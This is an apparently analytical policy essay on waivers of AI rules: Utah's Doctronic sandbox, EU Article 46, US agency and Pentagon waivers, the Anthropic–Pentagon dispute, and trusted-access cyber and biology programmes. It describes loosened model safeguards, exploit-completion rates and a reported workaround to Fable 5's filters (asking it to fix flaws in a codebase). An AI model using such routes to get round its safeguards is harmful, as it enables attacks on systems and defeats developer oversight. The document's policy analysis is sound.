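This is reassuring about the AI and the doctors together. It is much weaker evidence about the AI alone, because a doctor could catch its mistakes before the patient received the medicine. Better evidence would be how often doctors overruled the AI, for which the update gives no figure, and how serious the errors would have been if no one had caught them.

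Doctronic's application cited a study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which its AI proposed a treatment plan consistent with the clinician's 99.2% of the time. The company's chief executive co-wrote the study. More importantly, urgent care is a different task from renewing prescriptions. The danger in a renewal is often a slow change that the patient hasn't noticed, such as failing kidneys, and one conversation may not reveal it.

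Doctors raised this kind of concern soon after the pilot began. On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board sent the AI office a letter, signed by 11 of its 14 members, complaining that it had learned of the agreement too late. *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2026), a summary by the law firm Hooper Lundy, reports that the board strongly recommended suspending the pilot and considered itself the body best placed to assess it.

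The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the heads of the licensing division and the AI office said the pilot was already operating safely because a doctor reviewed every decision. They added that practising specialists had examined the plan before launch and that the board's role was advisory. They offered to share data on how often the AI and the doctors agreed.

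Two weeks later, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) recommended taking flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and similar medicines off the list of about 190 that the AI could renew. It also proposed that patients on certain blood thinners answer questions about bleeding before each renewal, see a doctor after about 90 days, and have recent laboratory results on file. The office made these proposals after board members raised concerns in public, which suggests that the board had found real problems. It doesn't show that patients were in danger, since doctors were still approving each renewal.

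In the memorandum, the office also considered whether to require Doctronic to see a patient's full medical record. The AI relies on pharmacy data, which include the medicines a patient has collected but not blood test results or a doctor's reasons for changing a dose. The office admitted that the missing information matters most in chronic disease, which is what Doctronic treats. But it rejected a strict requirement because many people have no regular doctor, including 22.1% of Utah adults by one estimate, and the service might help these people most. It proposed instead that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free video appointment, and note the reason if they declined both.

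The office is right that conventional care is a fair comparison. Pharmacists in Utah can already give a patient an emergency refill without seeing the full record, and busy clinics often renew prescriptions with little individual review. The office's other main argument, that the list already excluded the medicines for which a full record would matter most, is less convincing. The same memorandum asked for laboratory results before the AI renewed several drugs on the list, so the missing information clearly mattered for at least those drugs.

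The office also found a problem with liability. The agreement preserves patients' right to sue, but Doctronic's terms of service said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the limit for prescription renewals. Until then, a patient who had a stroke after a bad renewal might have had to persuade a court to disregard the terms in order to recover substantial damages.

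### The dispute over federal waivers

Doctronic's terms of service are relevant to the debate over the SANDBOX Act. The National Consumer Law Center joined a letter opposing the bill because companies could hold waivers for up to a decade. Cruz replies to critics that a sandbox "is not a free pass". IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, quotes him as saying, "Conduct that is illegal without AI will remain illegal with AI."

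Cruz is right about most of the law, since fraud, negligence and breach of contract would remain unlawful, but not about the waived rule, because a company needs a waiver only if its plan would otherwise break a rule. Private lawsuits are also a weaker substitute for that rule than he implies. The bill prevents OSTP from removing a consumer's right to sue, but does not prevent the company from limiting its liability in its terms of service, as Doctronic did. People who sue for negligence also often point to a safety rule that the defendant broke, and a company with a waiver could answer that the government had excused it from the rule.

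The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership* lists the US Chamber of Commerce and the Information Technology Industry Council among the bill's supporters. In it, Cruz warns that a Chinese victory in AI could bring surveillance and coercion to the rest of the world. Kraus accepts that American leadership in AI could benefit national security, but observes that some useful policies add rules, such as a proposal to require location tracking in advanced chips. The argument about competition with China applies to every rule that slows a company down, so it doesn't help an agency decide which rules to waive.

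A better argument for waivers is that delay also harms people. Cruz gives the example of AI that helps doctors diagnose strokes. A patient who would have recovered with such a tool is as badly off as one harmed by a faulty tool. Kraus cites a survey in which 44% of American developers said that government regulation had delayed their AI products. A trade association commissioned the survey, and the figure doesn't show which rules caused the delays or what those rules prevented. Even so, some regulations written for human drivers and clerks probably don't suit AI.

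Some supporters of sandboxes want a different bill from the SANDBOX Act. National Taxpayers Union's *Rethinking the SANDBOX Act* (2025) calls for better-designed American AI sandboxes and recommends learning from other countries. Congress could also learn from Utah, where the agency that enforces a rule has to sign each waiver of it and the state can end the waiver at any time. Supporters of the Act might object that agencies would refuse every waiver if their signature were required, because officials are blamed for accidents but not for products that never reach the market. Utah is only one case, but its licensing division signed the Doctronic agreement and then defended the pilot against its own medical board.

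## Emergency authorisations and waivers for government use

Government agencies that use AI sometimes seek exceptions to the rules the state has set for them, usually because they need to act quickly. In the EU, a separate authority must approve the exception, although in an emergency it may do so afterwards. In the United States, the agency seeking the exception often approves it itself.

### A flood under Article 46

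Suppose a river in an EU country floods and the emergency call centre receives thousands of calls in one night. A company has nearly finished software that ranks such calls so that rescue boats go first to the people in most danger. The AI Act treats software that sets priorities for emergency services as high-risk, so the company must normally complete a conformity assessment before anyone uses it, and it has completed about half of that assessment.

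Article 46 of the Act, reproduced in RGPD's *Derogation from conformity assessment procedure*, lets the national market surveillance authority authorise the software anyway, but only for exceptional reasons of public security or to protect life and health, the environment, or key industrial and infrastructural assets. AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 130* explains that quick access to new technology may be crucial in such cases.

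The authority must receive a reasoned request, which could come from the company or the rescue service because the article does not specify who sends it. The authorisation covers one specific system in one country, for a limited period while the company completes the assessment. The Act sets no maximum number of days, but the company must finish without undue delay.

The authority may grant the request only if it concludes that the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on accuracy, data quality and human oversight. Article 46 therefore postpones the proof of safety but leaves the safety requirements in place. If the software breaks those requirements by ranking callers with a foreign accent too low, the authority must refuse, even if it believes the flawed software would save more lives than an overwhelmed call centre.

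This condition is hard to apply in an emergency, because the authority has to conclude that the system complies before anyone has finished the assessment. The authority would have to rely on the company's test results and whatever documents exist, so a company that tested early has a much better chance of authorisation than one that left testing until last.

Because reading those documents might take days, police and civil protection authorities may start using a system without authorisation if there is an urgent and exceptional public security reason, or a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety. They must request authorisation during or after the use, without undue delay.

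If the authority refuses, the rescue service must stop using the system immediately and discard all the results. This rule makes more sense for police work than for floods. A police force that used an unassessed system to identify a looter would have to delete the match, although its officers would probably remember the name. In the flood, the boats have already been sent out based on the software's rankings, and deleting the rankings can't undo that. Deletion could also hurt the victims, because the family of someone ranked last would need the rankings as evidence. Letting a court or an independent authority keep a sealed copy would solve this.

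If the authority agrees, it informs the European Commission and the other member states, leaving out sensitive details of police operations. If none of them objects within 15 calendar days, the authorisation counts as justified under the Act. If a member state objects, or the Commission doubts that the system complies or that the authorisation is legal, the Commission consults the country and the company and then decides whether the authorisation is justified. If it isn't, the national authority must withdraw it.

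Article 46 does not suspend the authorisation during those 15 days, so a one-week flood would be over before the deadline for objections. The review matters more for longer authorisations. Still, this form of deemed approval is much safer than the one in the American SANDBOX Act, because an authority has already examined the system and only the second check ends when nobody objects.

Nobody knows yet how strictly authorities will apply these rules. The requirements for systems like the call-ranking software begin in December 2027, and no one needs a derogation from them until then. Article 46 does not apply to AI in medical devices and certain other regulated products, so companies must use whatever emergency procedure the product's own law provides.

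### American agencies that waive their own safeguards

The main rules for AI in US federal agencies are in memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. *Memo 25-21*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, summarises it as an instruction to remove bureaucratic barriers while managing the risks of "high-impact" AI. According to the National Law Review, AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights, safety or similar interests. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, keep them under human oversight and let people appeal.

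An agency must stop using a high-impact AI system that does not meet the requirements unless the agency's Chief AI Officer waives one or more of them, as the law firm Wiley explains in *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*. The officer must find in writing that, for that specific system, following the requirement would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical agency operations.

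Suppose that after a hurricane, a relief agency wants to award repair grants using software that estimates damage from aerial photographs. Proper testing would take two months, and families are sleeping in their cars. The Chief AI Officer could waive the testing but keep applicants' right to appeal. Unlike the European authority, the officer would not have to conclude that the software works. Because the waiver removes the testing requirement, appeals might be the first real test of the software's accuracy.

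The second ground is also loose, since an agency in a hurry can describe most delays as unacceptable. Some agencies have set themselves a stricter standard. According to the National Law Review, the National Archives lets its Chief AI Officer grant waivers only in "exceptional circumstances" and with a clear written determination.

According to Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*, agencies must report waivers to OMB and publish them with a justification. Published waivers are hard to find. Agencies may have granted very few, or they may publish them where outsiders do not look. An agency can also avoid needing a waiver by deciding that a system is not high-impact. A single public list, kept by OMB and showing "none" where an agency has granted none, would be a simple way to find out whether waivers are rare or just hard to find.

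M-25-21 still appears to be in force. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, signed on 5 June 2026, cites it as the existing guidance for ordinary government systems and as a model for national security systems. M-25-21 does not cover national security systems, according to Mondaq's *OMB Directs Agencies to Accelerate AI Adoption and Devise Governance Strategy*.

### Autonomous weapons and "urgent military need"

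The US Department of Defense (now also calling itself the Department of War) sets its own rules for autonomous weapons in *DoDD 3000.09* (2023). The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. It does not ban these weapons, but requires them to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that this does not require a person to approve each target. A commander's decision to launch the weapon after assessing the situation may be enough.

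Some of these weapons need a senior review in addition to the standard one. This review has two stages, according to a Congressional Research Service primer (2026). The Pentagon's policy chief, its research chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon before formal development begins. The policy chief, the vice chairman and the acquisition chief must then approve it before the military fields it.

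The Deputy Secretary of Defense may waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". For example, if an enemy started jamming the radio links that operators use to control drones, commanders might want drones that can choose targets on their own. The standard weapons review would still apply, but the three senior officials would not have to sign.

Human Rights Watch (2023) calls the waiver a significant loophole. It is unclear how much the Pentagon has used it. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had been required to undergo the senior review. The outlet noted that this could mean either that no weapon had met the criteria or that every weapon that did had received a waiver.

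Congress has since required the Secretary of Defense to notify the congressional defence committees of any waiver within 30 days, according to AGORA's summary of the law. The Secretary must give the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon and say how long the waiver should last. The committees learn of a waiver only after it is issued, and the summary includes no duty to inform the public.

NSPM-11 ordered the Secretary to update the directive within 90 days, by early September 2026, and to review it every year. No new version appears to be public, so the 2023 text presumably still applies. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the Secretary, worried that a rapid update could shorten testing or weaken human judgement over the use of force. *Defining Autonomy*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends that the definition of an autonomous weapon include software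 that selects targets and decides when to strike. That would bring more AI under the directive but also give the Pentagon more occasions to ask for waivers.

### Who asks and who decides

| Rule | Who wants the exception | Who grants it | Who else learns of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 46 of the AI Act | A company, rescue service or police force | The market surveillance authority | The Commission and other member states, which can object |
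| M-25-21 | A federal agency | The same agency's Chief AI Officer | OMB and the public |
| Directive 3000.09 | Part of the Defense Department | The same department's Deputy Secretary | Congress's defence committees |

A self-granted waiver has advantages. The Chief AI Officer of a relief agency knows what the software is for and what harm a delay would cause, and can decide in an afternoon. The Deputy Secretary outranks the commanders who want a weapon and can refuse them.

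But both officials answer to a boss who will take the blame if the programme is late. Delay hurts their own organisation, while much of the harm from a bad system falls on people outside it, such as a family wrongly refused a grant. The European authority is not perfectly independent either, because it belongs to the same state as the police force that applies to it. But it has a different job, and other countries can challenge its decision.

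American civilian agencies could copy the emergency part of Article 46 without losing any speed. The Chief AI Officer could grant a waiver for two weeks, and it would lapse unless OMB confirmed it. This would work less well for weapons, because no one can discard the result of a missile strike. For them, the outside check has to come before use, or at least before the military fields the weapon. (The AI Act offers no model here, since it excludes purely military systems.)

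### Anthropic's two limits on military use

In 2026 the Pentagon fought over a limit that it could not waive because a private company had set it. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, mostly without trouble. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes how the relationship broke down.

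Anthropic had already relaxed its rules for the military, much as developers do for other vetted customers. Its terms for defence work allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them through the software or see what the department asked Claude to do.

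In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The weapons dispute was mainly about future use. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon is not publicly known to use Claude or any similar model inside an autonomous weapon.

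The department's position was that the military, not its suppliers, decides how to fight. Secretary Pete Hegseth said other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over it. The best evidence for the department's worry about such a veto comes from Emil Michael, who negotiated on its behalf. He says Anthropic's leaders told him at a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic would then have been granting waivers by telephone, possibly during a battle, and a commander cannot reasonably depend on that.

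Thayer (2026) makes the more general version of this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration's position. He thinks a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates operational uncertainty. This is more convincing than the department's argument in court because it does not depend on Anthropic wanting to sabotage anything.

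On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept, or he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label that Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats contradict each other, because the first implies that Claude is dangerous to national security and the second that it is essential.

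Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designations followed in early March, under two laws. Anthropic told the court that the measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue.

### Two courts, two answers

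Because the department had relied on two laws, Anthropic had to sue in two courts. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for the company on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its criticism, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the first law's definition of a supply chain risk, which refers to sabotage or subversion by an "adversary".

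The department's evidence was thin, and its whole justification was in a four-page memorandum that Michael finished three days after Hegseth announced the result. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation, but undisputed evidence showed that the company cannot access a model once the department has installed it. The government then argued that Anthropic might deliver a poisoned update instead. Two days after writing that Anthropic was an unacceptable threat, Michael told Amodei by email that they were "very close" to a deal.

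Michael's role is another example of an applicant deciding its own case. The department's regulations require a risk assessment from its intelligence under secretary, who had no part in the contract talks. Michael provided the assessment instead, just after failing to negotiate the removal of the limits.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reached a different result under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April it declined to suspend the designation while the case continued, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage military technology during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September, it upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department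 of War* (2026).

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department had good grounds to see a security risk in continuing to build Claude into its systems. The majority judges had expressed concern about unpredictability at the May hearing, and Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But Lin records that the government conceded Claude is no riskier in this respect than any other such model, so unpredictability does not explain why the department excluded only Anthropic. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", dissented.

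Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for basing key parts of its ruling on a dictionary when Congress's own words showed what threats it had in mind. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even those who show no hostility (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The request was still pending in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the rehearing because the full court has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

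Under the current rulings, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems. It may also bar contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026), but it may not forbid them from dealing with Anthropic on anything else.

### What a state customer may demand

Nobody in the litigation disputed that the Pentagon may ask for an unrestricted model and buy from someone else if the developer refuses. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department switch suppliers. The courts disagreed about how much further the government may go when a developer refuses. Neither court decided whether the government could force a developer to supply an unrestricted model, because Hegseth did not carry out his threat to use the Defense Production Act.

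If a developer refuses to waive its limits on use, it is fair for the government to end the contract, but not to threaten the company's other business. A developer can still refuse if it risks losing only one customer. If it could lose every customer with a defence contract, it probably can't refuse, and its limits then last only until an official objects to them.

NSPM-11 has since turned the Pentagon's demand into general policy. Agencies must ensure that no company can prevent the use of a national security AI system, disable it, or materially change it without the government's approval. According to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*, this stops a developer from withdrawing a deployed model even over safety concerns. It is less clear that the rule forbids a contract term like Anthropic's, which gave the company no technical means of stopping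 anything.

The relevant agency heads must, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. But they may set up a process for waiving this requirement for up to a year where national security requires it. The agency that wants to keep the supplier would again grant its own waiver and report it to two White House advisers within 30 days. Such waivers could be useful. According to news reports cited in Lin's order, the National Security Agency began using Anthropic's Mythos model in the spring, weeks after the Pentagon called the company a threat.

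A demand for "all lawful uses" leaves the law as the limit. The Constitution and several statutes restrict government surveillance, though Amodei thinks they are out of date. For autonomous weapons, many of the detailed limits are in Directive 3000.09, which the department wrote, is now rewriting and can partly waive. Congress has not legislated on how reliable a military AI model must be. So if the supplier gives up its own limits, much of the decision about whether a model is ready to select targets falls to the customer that wants to use it.

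## Less-restricted models for users vetted by the developer

Few customers can bargain with an AI developer over its safeguards as the Pentagon did. Security firms and laboratories that need a model to refuse fewer requests usually apply for trusted access, which OpenAI and Anthropic both offer for cybersecurity and the life sciences.

### From application to access

Penetration testing companies break into clients' systems with their permission and report the weaknesses. Claude blocks part of this work, such as writing an exploit, so a company might apply to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which has had three tiers since October 2026.

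| Tier | Work it unlocks | Who may apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, confirming that a flaw is real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

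The Leeds company needs Red Team Access. The person applying shows photo identification, and the company gives its legal name, address and registration number. The company must also attest to several security measures, including background checks and the use of company-controlled devices.

The firm must then prove that it is a testing firm, either with a recent credit for discovering a publicly catalogued flaw or with a recognised accreditation. A small firm with neither must have been registered for at least a year, publish information about its services, employ two testers with offensive security certificates, and supply a recent test report, contract or client reference. Anthropic may still reject a firm that meets these requirements. A firm that qualifies only for Defense Access gets that tier while Anthropic reviews the rest of the application, and a rejected firm can reapply after seven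 days.

Approval at first covers only an approved company's own systems, so a firm that tests other people's systems needs a second approval for client work. Its clients may then receive a finished report, but may not prompt the model or see its raw output. Without these limits, one approved firm could pass on less-restricted Claude to anyone who paid.

At every tier, Anthropic still forbids the mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion and election interference. Its biology safeguards also stay on, and it warns that its filters may still block permitted security work. By default, it keeps approved users' data to look for misuse. It may narrow or withdraw access at any time, in its "sole discretion", if it sees activity that violates its policies.

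Two days is quick for a routine application but slow for a company that has just found an intruder in its network, as Hugging Face did. *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, in Infosecurity Magazine, quotes Alex Goller of the security firm Illumio as saying that one of OpenAI's new tiers "fixes the gap" that left Hugging Face's responders without a leading model. The tier fixes only part of that gap, because the models that Fortune named as refusing the work were Anthropic's, and approval from OpenAI has no effect on Claude. A company that wants help in an emergency has to apply beforehand to each developer whose models it might need.

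### One model under two sets of safeguards

Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, like the 5.1 pair before them, are one model with different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, vetted users pay the same starting price as Fable's customers, $8 per million input tokens (a token is a fragment of text, often a short word) and $40 per million output tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* says that in most applications, Fable's filters send flagged security questions to Opus 4.8 and biology questions to Opus 5; Mythos answers these questions itself for approved users.

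The filters make little difference for most users. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic reports a wider gap for the previous version on a coding test, with 55.8% for Fable 5.1 and 60.9% for Mythos 5.1. Fable and Mythos are the same model, so any difference in their scores comes from tasks that triggered a filter or from chance variation between runs.

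*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) describes two ways OpenAI loosens its safeguards. Daybreak Blue, the lower tier, gives approved users the general model GPT-5.6 Sol without the separate filters that screen security requests. Sol's training still makes it refuse some requests, such as those to attack a system in live use. Daybreak Red, the higher tier, therefore offers GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol that OpenAI has trained further to refuse less and to do certain security tasks better.

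OpenAI measured how often each model carried out advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or combining several flaws into one attack. Ordinary Sol completed 1.5% of them, Sol with Daybreak Blue 2.0%, the older GPT-5.5-Cyber 57.3%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber 95.0%. Switching off the filters made almost no difference to these requests because Sol's training alone stopped nearly all of them.

Daybreak Blue may still be useful, because the test consists of the kind of request that Blue is not meant to unlock. Most defenders want help analysing malware or investigating a break-in, and the announcement gives no comparable figure for those tasks. The 95.0% also means that a thief who got into Daybreak Red could expect much the same answers as an honest tester.

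### How OpenAI's programme grew

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 and now runs it under the name Daybreak. It argued at the launch that defenders should have its best models first, because many models with strong hacking abilities, some of them open-weight, would soon be widely available. Individuals who passed an automated identity check would face fewer obstacles, and OpenAI invited a limited set of organisations to use more permissive models. It also committed $10 million in credits to defensive work.

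| Month in 2026 | Model | What approved users gained |
|---|---|---|
| February | GPT-5.3-Codex | Fewer interruptions from safeguards |
| April | GPT-5.4-Cyber | Fewer refusals, and analysis of compiled software without its source code |
| May | GPT-5.5-Cyber | Authorised break-in tests, at first for defenders of critical infrastructure |
| August | GPT-5.6-Cyber | More help with exploits, and better performance on some tasks |

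OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced in April that the programme was growing to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. These figures describe the planned scale, not the number of people admitted. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* reported that US government agencies could not yet use GPT-5.4-Cyber, though OpenAI was discussing access with them.

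An example in OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how the access tiers differed in May. When asked for a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites, ordinary GPT-5.5 refused and offered a scanner that checks for vulnerable versions. An approved user got the exploit, which is useful for confirming that a repair has worked, but the model refused to run it against a live server. GPT-5.5-Cyber built the exploit and used it to break into a test server.

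The model cannot check whether a user has permission to attack a live server, so OpenAI relies on the user's identity and promises. Its current controls are identity verification, legal attestations, restrictions on use, monitoring and account security. Since September, individual members have also needed a physical security key to log in. The key makes it harder for an outsider to steal an approved account, but it doesn't guard against a member who lied in the application.

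Approved users now get added abilities as well as fewer refusals. OpenAI said that GPT-5.5-Cyber was mainly more permissive than GPT-5.5 and not meant to be much more capable, but it trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to be better at finding unknown flaws and building exploits. GPT-5.6-Cyber still did worse than ordinary Sol on one test of finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI attributes to the fact that it sometimes writes shorter reports. Sol with Daybreak Blue did best on a harder exploit test under standard conditions.

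OpenAI sets an upper limit on the capabilities it will release this way. It rated GPT-5.6-Cyber's hacking ability "High", below the "Critical" level in its safety framework. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that the August expansion came days after OpenAI delayed another model, Astra, because it had reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests. OpenAI has since made a GPT-6 Cyber, which appears in Anthropic's benchmark tables.

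Developers must decide how long an approval should last as they release new models. Programmers can request the Daybreak Red model by the tier's name, which OpenAI's *Daybreak Red* describes as an alias for the company's most advanced cybersecurity models. OpenAI can therefore put a stronger model behind the same name. Anthropic's programme also covers future models. Extending an approval to new models reduces paperwork, but a check strict enough for one model may be too lax for its successor. OpenAI avoided this problem in August by requiring separate approval for Daybreak Red, even from users who already had access to GPT-5.5-Cyber.

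Access is also harder to pass on than an ordinary subscription. Under terms that OpenAI published in June, before the current tiers, members could use the programme only for internal work and could not resell it or build it into products for customers. Security vendors now have a separate route for building the models into their own products. *OpenAI Introduces GPT-5.6-Cyber Security Model*, a news report from it-daily, lists Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks among the partners that can do this. Their customers can use the products without getting direct access to the models.

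### From Project Glasswing to open applications

Anthropic started with a much smaller group. In April 2026 it gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations under a programme called Project Glasswing, and released no public version. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that this was meant to give defenders time to repair important software before attackers had an equally good model. The programme began with 40 or 50 members, depending on the source, including Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in 15 countries in early June.

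A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of partners, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Three days after that, both models went offline because of US export controls.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government appeared to be worried about a way round Fable's safeguards. As Anthropic understood it, the method was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Programmers routinely make such requests, and because a model must find a flaw before it can fix it, a filter that stops it from looking for flaws also stops it from fixing them.

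According to Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a set of US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, five days before the public regained access to Fable 5. The government had let chosen users have the version with fewer safeguards while the version with more was still suspended. Officials may have trusted the vetting of users more than the filters, or they may simply have been more anxious to protect critical systems.

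In August Anthropic added a way for users to benefit from Mythos without being able to prompt it. A company can have Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product, search its code with Mythos 5. The company receives a list of flaws and suggested patches, and a person must approve each patch. Anthropic is also working with other security vendors to build Mythos into their tools the same way. A malicious customer could still learn about a flaw in code it had obtained, but could not tell Mythos to write an attack exploiting it.

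Fable 5.1, released in September, is allowed to search for software vulnerabilities but still not to develop exploits for them. This opened to every customer some work that had required special access in June, much as an agency might rewrite a rule it keeps waiving. Until October, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program covered only Opus and Sonnet models and had a single level of access. That month Anthropic expanded the program to include Mythos, its strongest security model, so security teams could apply for the model without being among the organisations chosen for Glasswing.

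Anthropic makes most of these decisions itself, but it reviews every application for Specialized Access "in collaboration with the US government". The programme's published rules do not specify whether officials can veto an applicant, or whether a foreign power company would be treated the same as an American one.

### Access for biologists

Biology programmes are less developed and harder to enter. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for select institutions that already have a service agreement with the company. They request an application through their account representative, and OpenAI considers their governance, biosafety and security controls, and what they want to do. Approved institutions get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but OpenAI still monitors for abuse and blocks anything associated with weapons.

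OpenAI does not list the controls it expects. A university might cite a biosafety committee that approves experiments, locked storage for dangerous samples, and restrictions on who can log in. Requiring such controls is reasonable because a laboratory can use its existing rules to catch a dangerous project that checking one scientist's passport would miss. But an independent biologist has no institution to supply these controls and cannot apply alone, as an independent security researcher can.

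Anthropic has also vetted users by hand for access to models without its output filters, checking whether an organisation was legitimate, followed its policies and protected its information. Its newer Life Sciences Verification Program gives researchers a version of Mythos whose biology safeguards allow professional research. Anthropic developed the program with the US government, had enrolled the first participants by September and planned to open it to more scientists.

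Users the developer has not vetted get weaker help. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported a backlash from AI researchers over the questions Fable 5 passed to an older model. In August, Anthropic confirmed that researchers in biology and chemistry would be limited to Opus models for now.

That restriction can matter a great deal for drug research. Nearly half of the proteins that Mythos 5.1 designed to attach to one of 12 targets did so, compared with a usual rate of 10–15%. Outside organisations checked the results in the laboratory. The comparison is Anthropic's own and does not show how well Opus would have done, but it suggests why a scientist would want access.

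### When a cloud company hosts the model

Many businesses use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft instead of buying it from Anthropic, but Anthropic still decides whether to loosen its security filters for them. The customer must link its cloud account to its application and prove that it administers the account. On one of Google's services, it must also turn on data sharing with Anthropic for each model and location it uses.

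The Cyber Verification Program requires by default that people review the warnings produced by Anthropic's automated monitoring, but Amazon's Bedrock service does not yet allow this review. For now, only Bedrock customers that Anthropic has exempted from data retention can join, so customers willing to be monitored have to wait.

Anthropic's planned solution, called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, stores the data in cloud infrastructure that the customer controls. Automated checks look for misuse, but by default the customer carries out any human review. This protects trade secrets and probably works against a single dishonest employee. It would work less well if the customer's management were behind the misuse, because management would then be judging its own conduct.

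OpenAI warned in April that it might limit its permissive models on other companies' platforms, where it may know less about the user and the purpose of a request. GPT-5.5-Cyber was not generally available through cloud hosts.

### What the programmes have achieved

CyberScoop reported that by early June, Mythos Preview had found more than 10,000 software vulnerabilities of high or critical severity since Glasswing began. This is a lot for about 50 organisations in two months, even if many were duplicates or hard to exploit. But the figure does not show how many were repaired, and nobody knows how many the same teams would have found with a public model. Axios cites experts who argue that many of the flaws AI tools find are neither new nor easy to exploit.

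OpenAI's figures come from its own staff's use of GPT-5.6-Cyber, so they are evidence of the model's abilities rather than of what the programme's members have done with it. The company reports finding more than 400 flaws in an operating system's kernel (its core) that could give an attacker greater control, and two in the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The nearest thing to evidence from a member is a testimonial in OpenAI's announcement from the technology chief of the security firm SpecterOps. He or she says the model took less than a day to finish work that earlier models had not resolved after weeks of occasional effort.

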